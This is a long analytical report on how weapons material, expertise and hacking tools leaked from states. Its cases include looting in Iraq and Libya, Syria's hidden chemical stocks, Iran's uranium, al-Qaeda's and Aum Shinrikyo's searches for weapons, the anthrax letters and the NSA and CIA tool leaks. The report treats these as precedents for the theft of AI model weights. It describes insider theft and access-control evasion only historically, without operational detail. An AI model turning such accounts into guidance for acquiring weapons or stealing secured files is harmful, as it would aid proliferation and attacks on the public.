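Iraq had no bomb-usable uranium in 2003, because the IAEA had shipped it out by 1994. About 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium remained under IAEA seals near the Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad. The guards left during the invasion, and in April people from nearby villages broke in. Most of them wanted the barrels, so they tipped the uranium powder onto the floor and used the barrels to store water and food. American soldiers later bought back more than a hundred barrels for $3 each. After a count in June, the IAEA estimated that about 10 kilograms of uranium compounds were missing, or one part in 50,000 of the stock. Much of that was presumably residue in the barrels.

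Looters took far more from al-Qaqaa, a military explosives plant. In October 2004 Iraqi officials told the IAEA that about 340 tonnes of high explosives had disappeared after 9 April 2003. The agency had sealed part of this stock because such explosives can compress the core of a nuclear weapon. A television crew travelling with American troops filmed barrels of explosives at the plant on 18 April, along with what looked like an IAEA seal, so at least some of the stock was still there after Baghdad fell. This counts against the Pentagon's suggestion that Saddam's forces might have moved it before the troops arrived.

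Other looters stripped factories that UN inspectors had monitored for years. They took machine tools and sometimes dismantled whole buildings, which required lorries, cranes and considerable organisation. In 2004 inspectors found engines from Iraqi missiles in scrapyards in Jordan and Rotterdam.

Chemical shells and rockets left over from before 1991 also lay scattered around the country. They were not the active stockpile the American government had expected. According to the New York Times, American and Iraqi troops found about 5,000 of them between 2004 and 2011, and the CIA bought at least 400 rockets from a single Iraqi seller. In May 2004 insurgents used a sarin shell in a roadside bomb, and two American soldiers needed treatment. American investigators thought the bombers had probably mistaken it for an ordinary shell.

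### Chemists in Islamic State

The worst leak from Iraq's chemical programme was the loss of its specialists, and the effects took about ten years to appear. In May 2003 the American occupation authorities dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs, and many weapons specialists lost their jobs. Salih al-Sabawi, known as Abu Malik, had worked at Muthanna, Saddam's main chemical weapons plant. According to the American military, he joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and later worked on chemical weapons for its successor, Islamic State, until an air strike killed him in January 2015.

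Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, which gave it university laboratories, industrial chemicals and more people to recruit. American forces captured one of these recruits, Suleiman al-Afari, in early 2016. He told the Washington Post that he had been a geologist at the industry ministry and had agreed when the group asked him to help supply its production of mustard agent. Early reports had described him as one of Saddam's weapons specialists, but his account indicates that former weapons staff were only part of the workforce.

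The research company IHS counted at least 52 chemical attacks by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria up to November 2016, including some with chlorine and sulphur mustard. The mustard's poor quality suggested that the group had made it rather than found it in an old stockpile. These weapons injured many people but killed far fewer than the group's guns and ordinary bombs did.

Unlike most of the Soviet emigrants, Abu Malik had colleagues and laboratories, and no police force in Mosul was looking for him. Even so, Islamic State is not known to have made a usable nerve agent.

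In June 2014 the group also captured Muthanna, where, Iraq told the UN, about 2,500 decaying sarin rockets lay in a bunker damaged by bombing in 1991. Staff watched on security cameras as the intruders looted equipment and then disabled the cameras. No evidence has emerged that Islamic State ever used the rockets. It wanted chemical weapons and employed people who understood them, but apparently found it easier to make new ones than to use the old stock.

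### Missiles, mustard and uranium in Libya

Gaddafi had acquired about 20,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can fire from the shoulder, by an American estimate. When rebels overran his depots in 2011, fighters drove away with crates of them. By early 2012 an American-funded effort had located about 5,000. The other 15,000 cannot all be assumed loose, because the estimate covered decades of purchases and NATO had bombed many depots. Nobody had a reliable count of the missiles that existed when the war began.

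UN investigators later traced Libyan missiles to Chad, Mali, Tunisia and Lebanon. The harm has been smaller than many officials feared. No public evidence links a Libyan missile to an attack on an airliner. Most of the missiles were SA-7s, a 1960s Soviet design whose batteries deteriorate. But some still worked, and in July 2016 a militia near Benghazi shot down a helicopter carrying three French soldiers, reportedly with one of these missiles.

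Libya's chemical weapons stayed where they were. The government had destroyed about half of its mustard agent before the war interrupted the work, leaving some 11 tonnes, most of it at Ruwagha, a depot deep in the desert. International inspectors returned in November 2011 and found that stock intact. The new government then declared several hundred mustard-filled shells Gaddafi had concealed. Libya finished destroying the mustard in early 2014, but about 500 tonnes of chemicals for making weapons remained until 2016, when a Danish ship collected them for destruction in Germany. By then Islamic State controlled Sirte, a few hours' drive from the depot.

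Thousands of drums of natural uranium concentrate also stayed in southern Libya after Gaddafi's fall. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that ten drums, containing about 2.5 tonnes, were missing from a site outside the government's control. Forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, who controls eastern Libya, soon said they had found the drums about five kilometres away. They suggested that fighters from Chad had taken the drums, thinking they held weapons or ammunition. The IAEA later confirmed that only a relatively small amount was still missing.

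### What Assad gave up and what he kept

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. To avoid American air strikes, Assad joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of them out of Syria in June 2014, during the civil war and just before Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria that summer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, has confirmed in its monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), that all the chemicals removed that year and 27 production facilities have been destroyed.

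Assad's declaration of his chemical weapons was incomplete. Inspectors raised 26 issues about it and had resolved only seven when he fell. Four days later, the OPCW (2024) warned that significant amounts of chemical weapons might be undeclared, and that it had never been able to verify what happened to some of those he did declare.

Assad seems to have kept custody of the hidden part of his chemical stock during the war. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW inspector, told the UN Security Council in March 2026 that Assad's forces moved chemicals and equipment out of threatened sites before the opposition could take them (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Assad's officials always said they had never lost control of any of the stock. They had lied about much else, but there is no well-established case of rebels capturing part of it.

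Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the final offensive, promised to protect the chemical sites, as Britain's David True noted in *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*. But it first had to find them, and Phillips pointed out that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the programme and that any surviving documents would not cover material moved in Assad's last weeks. The OPCW had a list of 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Air strikes had left unexploded bombs at some of these sites.

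In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about a site near Aleppo with 75 undeclared cylinders and some large containers for precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic agents. Inspectors could not get there until late January 2026, partly because of the danger, and by then the cylinders were gone. They found more than a dozen of the containers empty. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw pieces that "may have been part of gas cylinders", according to the OPCW's February 2026 report.

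The scrapyard story is plausible, given what happened to the Iraqi missile engines. But it could also be used to cover up a theft, and the inspectors could not match the fragments to 75 cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which was still incomplete in May. Until it produces firmer evidence, the cylinders count as missing, though there is no evidence that anyone took them to use as weapons.

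The inspectors left Syria in March 2026 because of the war in the region and resumed their visits that spring. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in central Syria and the northern coastal area. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. But the new government had invited the inspectors and given them more than 60,000 pages of documents, and the find was consistent with the gaps inspectors had been reporting since 2014.

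In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, announced this in November and said a team had just found what it believed to be more equipment from the programme (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Two days later Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

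These munitions had lain in undeclared stores for about 17 months after the government fell. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that any remaining stocks could still fall into the wrong hands. Some may already have. Inspectors can detect a theft from a declared stock by checking it against a list. Nobody outside Assad's programme had a list of the hidden weapons, so a looter could have emptied a store in December 2024 without creating a discrepancy in inspectors' records.

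### Iran's unverified uranium

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. By the agency's measure, that was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran kept the uranium in steel cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so a few lorries could move all of it.

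Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In March the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he believed a significant amount of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Analysts have reported that the complex's access tunnels are blocked.

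The IAEA also still doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief confirmed that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country (Press TV, 2026, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*).

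So far, inspectors have lost the ability to verify Iran's uranium stockpile, but no leakage is publicly known. If the uranium is behind blocked tunnels, thieves would have as much trouble reaching it as inspectors. The agency also has a figure from before the bombing to compare with whatever it eventually finds, which it never had for Assad's hidden weapons.

But the bombing could make a theft easier to hide. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, less than a tenth of the stock, contains enough uranium-235 for one bomb. If inspectors return and find that much missing, Iran could say that the strikes had ruptured some cylinders, and this might be true. Like Smirnov at Luch, a thief in Iran could pass off the missing uranium as expected losses, but these losses would be much larger and nobody would have measured them.

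### What looters took and what they left

| Holding | Taken or missing | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, Iraq | Barrels, about 10 kg of uranium compounds | Nearly all the uranium |
| Al-Qaqaa, Iraq | About 340 tonnes of explosives | Unclear |
| Muthanna, Iraq | Equipment | Old sarin rockets, as far as is known |
| Libyan arms depots | Anti-aircraft missiles, number unknown | Unclear |
| Ruwagha, Libya | Nothing known | Mustard agent and precursors |
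| Uranium store, southern Libya | Ten drums, mostly recovered | Thousands of drums |
| Site near Aleppo, Syria | 75 cylinders, contents of a dozen containers | The containers |

Size and weight explain little about what looters took. They moved hundreds of tonnes of explosives and dismantled factories, yet hardly anyone at Tuwaitha seems to have wanted even a small amount of uranium. Size and weight matter more to a thief like Smirnov, who has to get past a gate, than to people with lorries and several weeks.

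The price a looter could get locally explains more. Barrels, scrap metal, explosives and anti-aircraft missiles all had users or buyers nearby. Natural uranium is useless in a bomb without an enrichment plant, and an Iraqi villager had no buyer for it. Demand can also change quickly. Hardly anyone was selling Iraq's old chemical rockets until the CIA started paying for them, and then one man was able to supply hundreds.

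The effect of guards is harder to judge. Ruwagha was remote and its contents were dangerous to handle, so its stock might have survived without guards. The guards at Tuwaitha had left, so they cannot explain why the uranium stayed there. Guards would probably have made the most difference at al-Qaqaa and the Libyan arms depots, which held things that armed groups knew how to use. An army with too few soldiers to guard every site should therefore start with the sites that hold what local fighters want, even if its government is more worried about uranium.

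Ignorance probably protected some material and endangered other material. The men who took the Libyan drums apparently abandoned them once they knew what was inside. But the bombers who used the sarin shell do not seem to have known what they had, and a scrap dealer near Aleppo may have cut up chemical weapons without realising it. Similarly, someone looting a computing centre for its processors could take a drive of AI model weights by accident. Ignorance is poor protection against a group that has recruited former insiders. Islamic State had done so and still left the rockets at Muthanna, which the rockets' age and the danger of handling them explain better than ignorance does.

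None of these looters had access to the most dangerous material, because it had already been removed. Iraq's highly enriched uranium had left by 1994, the last of Libya's went to Russia in December 2009, and Assad's declared chemicals were gone by mid-2014. The villagers' indifference to natural uranium at Tuwaitha is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to Iran's uranium if the government fell. Iran's stock is portable, much closer to weapons grade, and famous enough that any looter would know somebody might pay for it.

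## When insiders and factions served or became mass killers

The looters in Iraq and Libya mostly took things they could sell or use at home. Groups that want to kill thousands of strangers are much rarer, but some have sought out people with access to state weapons or training in making them. Al-Qaeda consulted two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the 11 September 2001 attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, sought to buy weapons and expertise in Russia. The FBI concluded that an army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and no group is known to have been involved.

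### The scientists who met bin Laden

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood helped start Pakistan's uranium enrichment project and designed the Khushab reactor, which makes plutonium for bombs. Chaudhry Abdul Majeed was an expert on nuclear fuel. Albright and Higgins (2002) note in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* that press reports linked Majeed to a laboratory that separated plutonium. Pakistani officials said that neither man had worked on the weapons themselves.

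Mahmood called Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of all Muslims and wanted to supply other Islamic countries with enriched uranium and plutonium. In March 1999 Pakistani intelligence recommended moving him from Khushab to a desk job, and he left the nuclear programme. The next year he and Majeed founded a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, which printed textbooks and started building a flour mill in Afghanistan. The charity depended on the approval of the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda.

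In August 2001 the two men spent two or three days at a compound in Kabul with Osama bin Laden, his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda officials. According to Pakistani officials, bin Laden said he had, or could get, radioactive material through an Uzbek militant group, and the scientists replied that it would not make a nuclear weapon. The White House's *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001) says that an associate of bin Laden asked how to turn nuclear material into a weapon, and that Mahmood described the infrastructure a weapons programme needs.

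Pakistan detained both men that October at the United States' request. Mahmood at first denied any nuclear cooperation. He and Majeed changed their story after the Taliban fled Kabul and a search of the charity's offices found notes on basic nuclear physics, papers about anthrax and a plan to kidnap an American attaché. Mahmood also failed about six lie detector tests, which he blamed on his age and health. Such tests are unreliable, so the change of story is better evidence that he had something to hide. Pakistan concluded that both men had broken their secrecy oaths but did not prosecute them, reportedly because a trial would embarrass the country and might expose nuclear secrets.

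A senior Pakistani nuclear official put the chance that the pair had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "less than zero", since such work takes dozens of people and millions of dollars. That is a good reason to doubt that they supplied a finished bomb, but they could still have given useful help. Albright and Higgins think the scientists outlined the steps and equipment involved for al-Qaeda. Mahmood also knew how to run a large project that relied on secret imports, and orders for a charity would have been good cover for more such imports.

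He could also have recruited colleagues. American officials told USA Today that the Taliban and al-Qaeda had approached at least ten Pakistani nuclear scientists in two years. Several agreed but said they would need their government's permission. Investigators wanted to question two other veterans of the programme, but Pakistan had sent them to Myanmar on a research project shortly after 11 September and declined to call them back.

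None of this gave al-Qaeda any uranium. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official review of American intelligence, reports that in May 2002 experts from the CIA and the US Department of Energy found no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Albright (2002) argued in a separate essay that al-Qaeda would probably have acquired nuclear weapons eventually if it had stayed in Afghanistan. But he and Higgins thought it highly unlikely that the scientists could have helped it make its own plutonium or enriched uranium there, so his forecast depended on somebody else losing enough of either material for a bomb.

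### What al-Qaeda tried to buy

Al-Qaeda's search for nuclear material began in Sudan in about 1993. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium there, and that a test in Cyprus found it genuine. The story comes from Jamal al-Fadl, who left al-Qaeda in 1996 and testified in a New York court in 2001. He had seen a container that supposedly came from South Africa, but not its contents, and he knew of the test only secondhand. Natural uranium would have been useless for a bomb, and South Africa probably had not lost enough enriched uranium to make one. American searches in Afghanistan found no weapons-usable material.

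Al-Qaeda's later attempts also failed. In *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Weapons*, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort to find out whether al-Qaeda had nuclear weapons, describes a series of scams against the group's buyers. Al-Qaeda also reportedly approached associates of A. Q. Khan, whose private resale business supplied governments, but they turned the group down.

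In November 2001 al-Zawahiri told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that anyone with $30 million could buy suitcase bombs from a disgruntled Russian scientist. Peter Bergen, who reviewed al-Qaeda's weapons work for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, considers the claim psychological warfare. No such bomb has ever been found, and al-Zawahiri may have borrowed Alexander Lebed's story about missing Russian devices.

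Al-Qaeda made more progress with pathogens. It recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States. The WMD Commission found that the biological programme had run at several sites for two years before September 2001 and was further along than American analysts had believed.

Bergen calls the whole effort amateurish and cites a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for chemical and biological work. Both descriptions could be right, since analysts had expected very little. Harmouch says that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, but the commission doubted reports that al-Qaeda had isolated its main agent. As far as is known, Ahmed contributed skills he had learned while working for a state, but no cultures from its stocks.

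### Aum Shinrikyo in Russia

Money and scientists were not enough for Aum to succeed. It had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited about 300 scientists, by Bergen's account. After the Soviet collapse, it gained thousands of followers in Russia, sent delegations to leading politicians and scientists, and tried to recruit staff at the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow. Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of its leaders, made eight trips to Russia in 1994. He wrote in his diary that the sect would pay up to $15 million for a nuclear device.

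Aum brought home a military transport helicopter and a Kalashnikov rifle to copy, but no nuclear material or technology. Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who stole uranium at Luch in 1992, had hoped for $500. He didn't have enough for a bomb, but the gap between that sum and what Aum could pay suggests that he didn't know anyone would pay a fortune for uranium, and that Aum didn't know whom to ask.

In March 1995 Aum released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring many more. One of Aum's senior members later testified that Oleg Lobov, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, had sold the sect instructions for making sarin. Lobov denied it, and no public evidence confirms it. If true, it would be the clearest case of a state's weapons knowledge reaching people who used it for mass murder.

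### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill, according to the Justice Department. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had shared with other laboratories.

Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain and tested them for four genetic variants they had found in the letters. Eight samples had all four, and investigators linked all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, at Fort Detrick. Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist, was responsible for the flask, though more than a hundred other people may have had access to its contents. The envelopes had printing defects that pointed to a post office in Frederick, where he lived, and he had worked unusually late in his laboratory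 shortly before the mailings. Government Technology, a trade magazine, judged the case against him strong but mostly circumstantial.

Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone (Truthout's *DOJ, FBI Close Investigation Into 2001 Anthrax Attacks* quotes their announcement). No court tested the evidence, and the FBI had already spent years on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on how investigators ruled him out.

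A year later a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee thought the strength of the match was unlikely to be quantifiable, because laboratories had shared cultures, so the samples were not independent, and the same variants might have arisen in a different flask. It also examined a disputed sample that Ivins had submitted, which the FBI believed he had chosen to mislead investigators. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on the science alone.

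That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the case against Ivins dependent on the circumstantial evidence. The case that the strain came from a laboratory authorized to hold it is much stronger. Whoever sent the letters did so when the United States had no coup, unpaid guards or collapsing government.

Bergen argues that biological weapons are hard to use, since one of the country's leading specialists killed only five people with them. But he concedes it is unclear whether Ivins wanted to infect many people or a chosen few. Some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which is odd for someone trying to kill as many people as possible. The death toll is therefore weak evidence of how many people such an insider could kill if he tried.

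Aum had also released anthrax, in Tokyo in 1993, and apparently made nobody ill because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The sect had far more money and staff than one army microbiologist, but a state had given him access to a dangerous strain and years of practice with it.

### The attempt on a Pakistani frigate

Pakistan's army kept control of its warheads through the 1999 coup, but the armed forces have struggled to keep militants out of their ranks. Bunn points to well-organised attacks on the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi and the Mehran naval base, both apparently with inside help. On 6 September 2014 a group that included serving or former naval officers tried to seize the frigate Zulfiqar at the Karachi dockyard. Al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, which had announced its existence three days earlier, claimed the attack and said its men had meant to fire the ship's missiles at American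 warships.

The crew and guards fought off the attackers. Pakistan's defence minister told parliament that they could not have got in without inside help, and a naval court later sentenced five officers to death. Al-Qaeda had a strong motive to exaggerate how close the attack came to succeeding. A frigate also needs a crew of well over a hundred, so a few officers would have needed many more accomplices to sail and fight it.

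The ship carried no nuclear weapons and the intended targets were military, so this was not an attempt at mass killing of the kind Aum planned. But it is the closest known case to a rogue unit acting for al-Qaeda. The officers planned to use a weapon themselves rather than hand it over, so al-Qaeda would not have had to learn how to use it.

### Why buyers and sellers seldom met

| Case | What they wanted | What they got | Main obstacle |
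|---|---|---|---|
| Aum in Russia | A nuclear device | A helicopter and a rifle | Found no nuclear seller |
| Al-Qaeda in Sudan | Bomb material | Unverified uranium, if any | Probably fraud |
| Al-Qaeda and the Pakistani scientists | Help with a bomb | Advice | No bomb material |
| Al-Qaeda's biological programme | A pathogen for mass killing | Equipment, perhaps cultures | Skill, then the invasion |
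| Karachi, 2014 | A warship | Nothing | Guards and crew |
| Anthrax letters | Unclear | Dangerous spores | None before the attack |

People trying to sell stolen uranium kept meeting undercover police, while al-Qaeda's buyers kept meeting con men. These problems made each other worse, because a buyer who has been cheated wants to test the goods, and a seller who fears the police does not want to hand over a sample or meet twice. The stings may have prevented more sales than the ones that ended in arrests, because anyone who read about them had reason to distrust strangers who offered a high price.

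Al-Qaeda's leaders also wanted the weapons that were hardest to get. Mowatt-Larssen argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that they chose weapons for their effect rather than for how easy they were to acquire. Al-Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better", but no such attack followed. A group willing to use weapons that were easier to get might have done more harm.

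Harmouch gives most of the credit to American pressure after 2001, and warns that it has eased. She cites a 2024 UN report of up to eight new al-Qaeda training camps in Afghanistan, where American intelligence agencies now see much less. In 2022 al-Qaeda published a book in which a former deputy of the group urges jihadists to fund weapons research and place talented young people in leading universities. Such writings show intent, which was already fairly clear. Some of Harmouch's older examples are also weaker than they look. She cites José Padilla's mission to build a radiological bomb in the United States, but Bergen notes that prosecutors had dropped that allegation by the time of his trial.

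Bergen thought the chance of any terrorist group getting a nuclear bomb was close to zero. Al-Qaeda's record before 2001 supports him, because after five years of safety in Afghanistan it was hardly any closer to having one. Harmouch has the better case on biological weapons, where two years of work had gone largely unnoticed until soldiers found the papers. Terrorists also still wanted finished weapons. Bunn reports that in 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian nuclear weapons stores and, apparently, the trains that carry warheads.

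### Belief and money

An insider who wants money has to find a buyer, and each approach risks alerting the police. Better pay may also remove his reason to steal, as it probably would have for Smirnov. But Mahmood had a long career and a high civilian award, and a pay rise would hardly have changed his view of who should have the bomb. He also knew whom he wanted to help, so he did not need to advertise. Islamic State's Iraqi specialists likewise had an employer nearby.

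Belief is easier to notice than debt, though. Mahmood gave speeches and wrote articles, and Pakistan had moved him away from the Khushab reactor two years before he met bin Laden. The move cut him off from plutonium but left him with his knowledge, his contacts, a grievance and plenty of free time. His motives may also have been mixed. He said he went to ask bin Laden for $3 million for development projects, and a charity that needed the Taliban's approval could not easily refuse the Taliban's friends.

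Neither motive fits Ivins well. Prosecutors suggested that he feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine he worked on and thought an attack would revive interest in it. In 2011 a panel led by a psychiatrist concluded that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it. If the FBI was right about him, he didn't need a buyer, so a sting or a swindler could not have stopped him.

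A rule against working alone might have stopped him, as it might have stopped Smirnov. Anthropic's requirement that two people approve any access to its model weights also guards against an insider acting alone. A government that stole the weights would need a similar rule for its own staff. The rule would not stop a group like the one in Karachi, whose members could have approved each other's requests.

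## How government hacking tools leaked and who used them

In the 2010s, the United States lost hacking tools from two intelligence agencies, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). A CIA employee acting alone took the CIA's tools, but nobody has publicly established who took the NSA's. These losses are the closest precedent for AI weights leaking from a state, because both are secret files that a thief can copy exactly. Within months of the NSA leak, other people had used some of the leaked tools in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

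### What the Shadow Brokers had

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an online auction of NSA hacking tools and posted a genuine sample for free. None of the files the group released over the following months dated from after 2013, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a November 2017 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The tools may therefore have left the NSA about three years before the auction, though a thief could have copied an old archive more recently.

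The NSA may have learned early that it had lost some of its tools. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) cites four people with knowledge of the investigation, whose main theory was that an operative had carelessly left tools on a remote computer around 2013 and Russian hackers had found them. The operative admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, but did not warn the companies whose products the tools could break into. It felt no obligation to warn anyone because the sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using the tools on American or allied networks.

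However, carelessness on one mission cannot explain the whole collection. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article mentions presentations and other files that operatives do not use for hacking, some apparently taken at different times. The group also had complete tool kits, which suggests that an insider may have walked out with a drive. Harold Martin, a contractor who had filled his house, shed and car with secret material, had many of the same files, but officials did not believe he had deliberately supplied them. Russian hackers had also copied tools that an NSA developer kept on his home computer.

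After 15 months, investigators still could not say whether the agency had suffered a hack, an insider's leak or both. American officials suspected Russia, partly because the group published the tools instead of quietly selling them. Publication is weak evidence of Russian involvement, since the group also tried to sell the tools and found hardly any bidders. The United States has not publicly charged anyone as the source.

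### A month's head start

The most dangerous of the tools was EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post article from May 2017. One former employee said using it "was like fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. A fix would have protected everyone who installed it, including the US military, but the NSA would have lost one of its best sources of intelligence, and it kept the flaw secret.

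The sample posted in August 2016 gave the government less reason to keep the tools secret. A former senior official told the Post that the tools had by then lost some of their use for spying, so the government decided to alert the companies affected. It is unclear when the NSA told Microsoft. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers posted screenshots showing that they had the Windows tools. Microsoft cancelled its regular February security update and released a fix on 14 March. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, infers that the NSA warned the company because of the screenshots.

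The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. That day the national security blog emptywheel (2017) argued that the NSA had had at least 96 days since the screenshots to warn Microsoft. The blog also quoted Microsoft as saying that only reporters had contacted the company about the released material. Microsoft then announced that it had already dealt with all but three of the published tools. Microsoft's denial and the Post's account could both be true if the NSA had reported the flaws without mentioning the Shadow Brokers.

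Microsoft's customers thus had a month to install the fix before the tool became public. They needed more time than usual, or a more prominent warning, because the Shadow Brokers had released finished tools that even a novice could use. Attackers who have only a description of a flaw need time and talent to turn it into a working tool.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, 28 days after the publication, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It locked more than 200,000 computers, according to Fortune (2017). British hospitals turned patients away, and the attack also hit Russia's interior ministry and tax offices in Brazil. The British government later estimated that the attack cost its health service £92 million and forced it to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of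 millions of dollars to several billion. On the first day, a security researcher found a way to switch the program off, which limited the damage.

Many people blamed criminals because of the ransom demand. In December 2017 the United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility, and the next year American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer.

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, starting in Ukraine and spreading to companies that did business there. It also displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data it destroyed. FedEx put its loss at $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

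Both attacks used leaked NSA tools (Axios, *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked*, 2019), but the tools did not cause all the damage. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached some computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. The Russian military presumably had other tools too. The $10 billion is therefore an upper limit on what the leak cost in that attack, and the true figure may be much lower.

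In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tools to the theft of some of the US military's Tomahawk missiles. A missile can be fired only once, but two governments apparently used the same NSA tool within seven weeks of each other, so the comparison understates the danger of reuse. The comparison also overstates how hard the tools are to defend against, because a software company can send out an update that protects computers around the world, and buildings can't be protected from missiles that way.

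### Chinese use before the publication

At least one group had a version of an NSA tool before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The security company Symantec found that Buckeye, an espionage group linked to China, used it on 31 March 2016 against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers didn't release their version of the tool until April 2017.

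How Buckeye got the tool is unknown. The evidence in Symantec's *Buckeye* best fits the group noticing an NSA attack and rebuilding the tool from traces in recorded network traffic. Buckeye's version differed from the published one and seemed newer. The group also never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, so it probably had only a few of those tools. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had got into a badly protected NSA server or had help from an insider.

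Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its version of the tool until at least September 2018. Buckeye may have kept operating unnoticed or passed the tool to another group. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group’s Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) describes a near-copy of a different NSA tool that another Chinese group, APT31, was using as early as 2014.

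These cases make the NSA's silence after 2013 look riskier. Two private companies later found foreign use of NSA tools that had gone publicly unreported for years, so an agency cannot safely assume that nobody else has its tools just because its sensors detect nothing. The NSA's sensors did not necessarily fail, since they may not have been set to detect the tools that the Chinese groups copied.

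If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the NSA exposed the tool by using it. Model weights are safer in this respect because they stay on the operator's computers while the model runs, and even distillation does not expose them.

### Joshua Schulte and Vault 7

Joshua Schulte, who leaked the CIA's hacking tools, wrote software for the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the agency that builds them. Managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after he had a dispute with a colleague. The next month he restored his own access to a project he had left. Managers noticed, warned him and removed the developers' administrator powers, but he had secretly kept a session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used that session to copy the centre's development archives from the backups, then deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archives to WikiLeaks, a website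 that publishes secret documents. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

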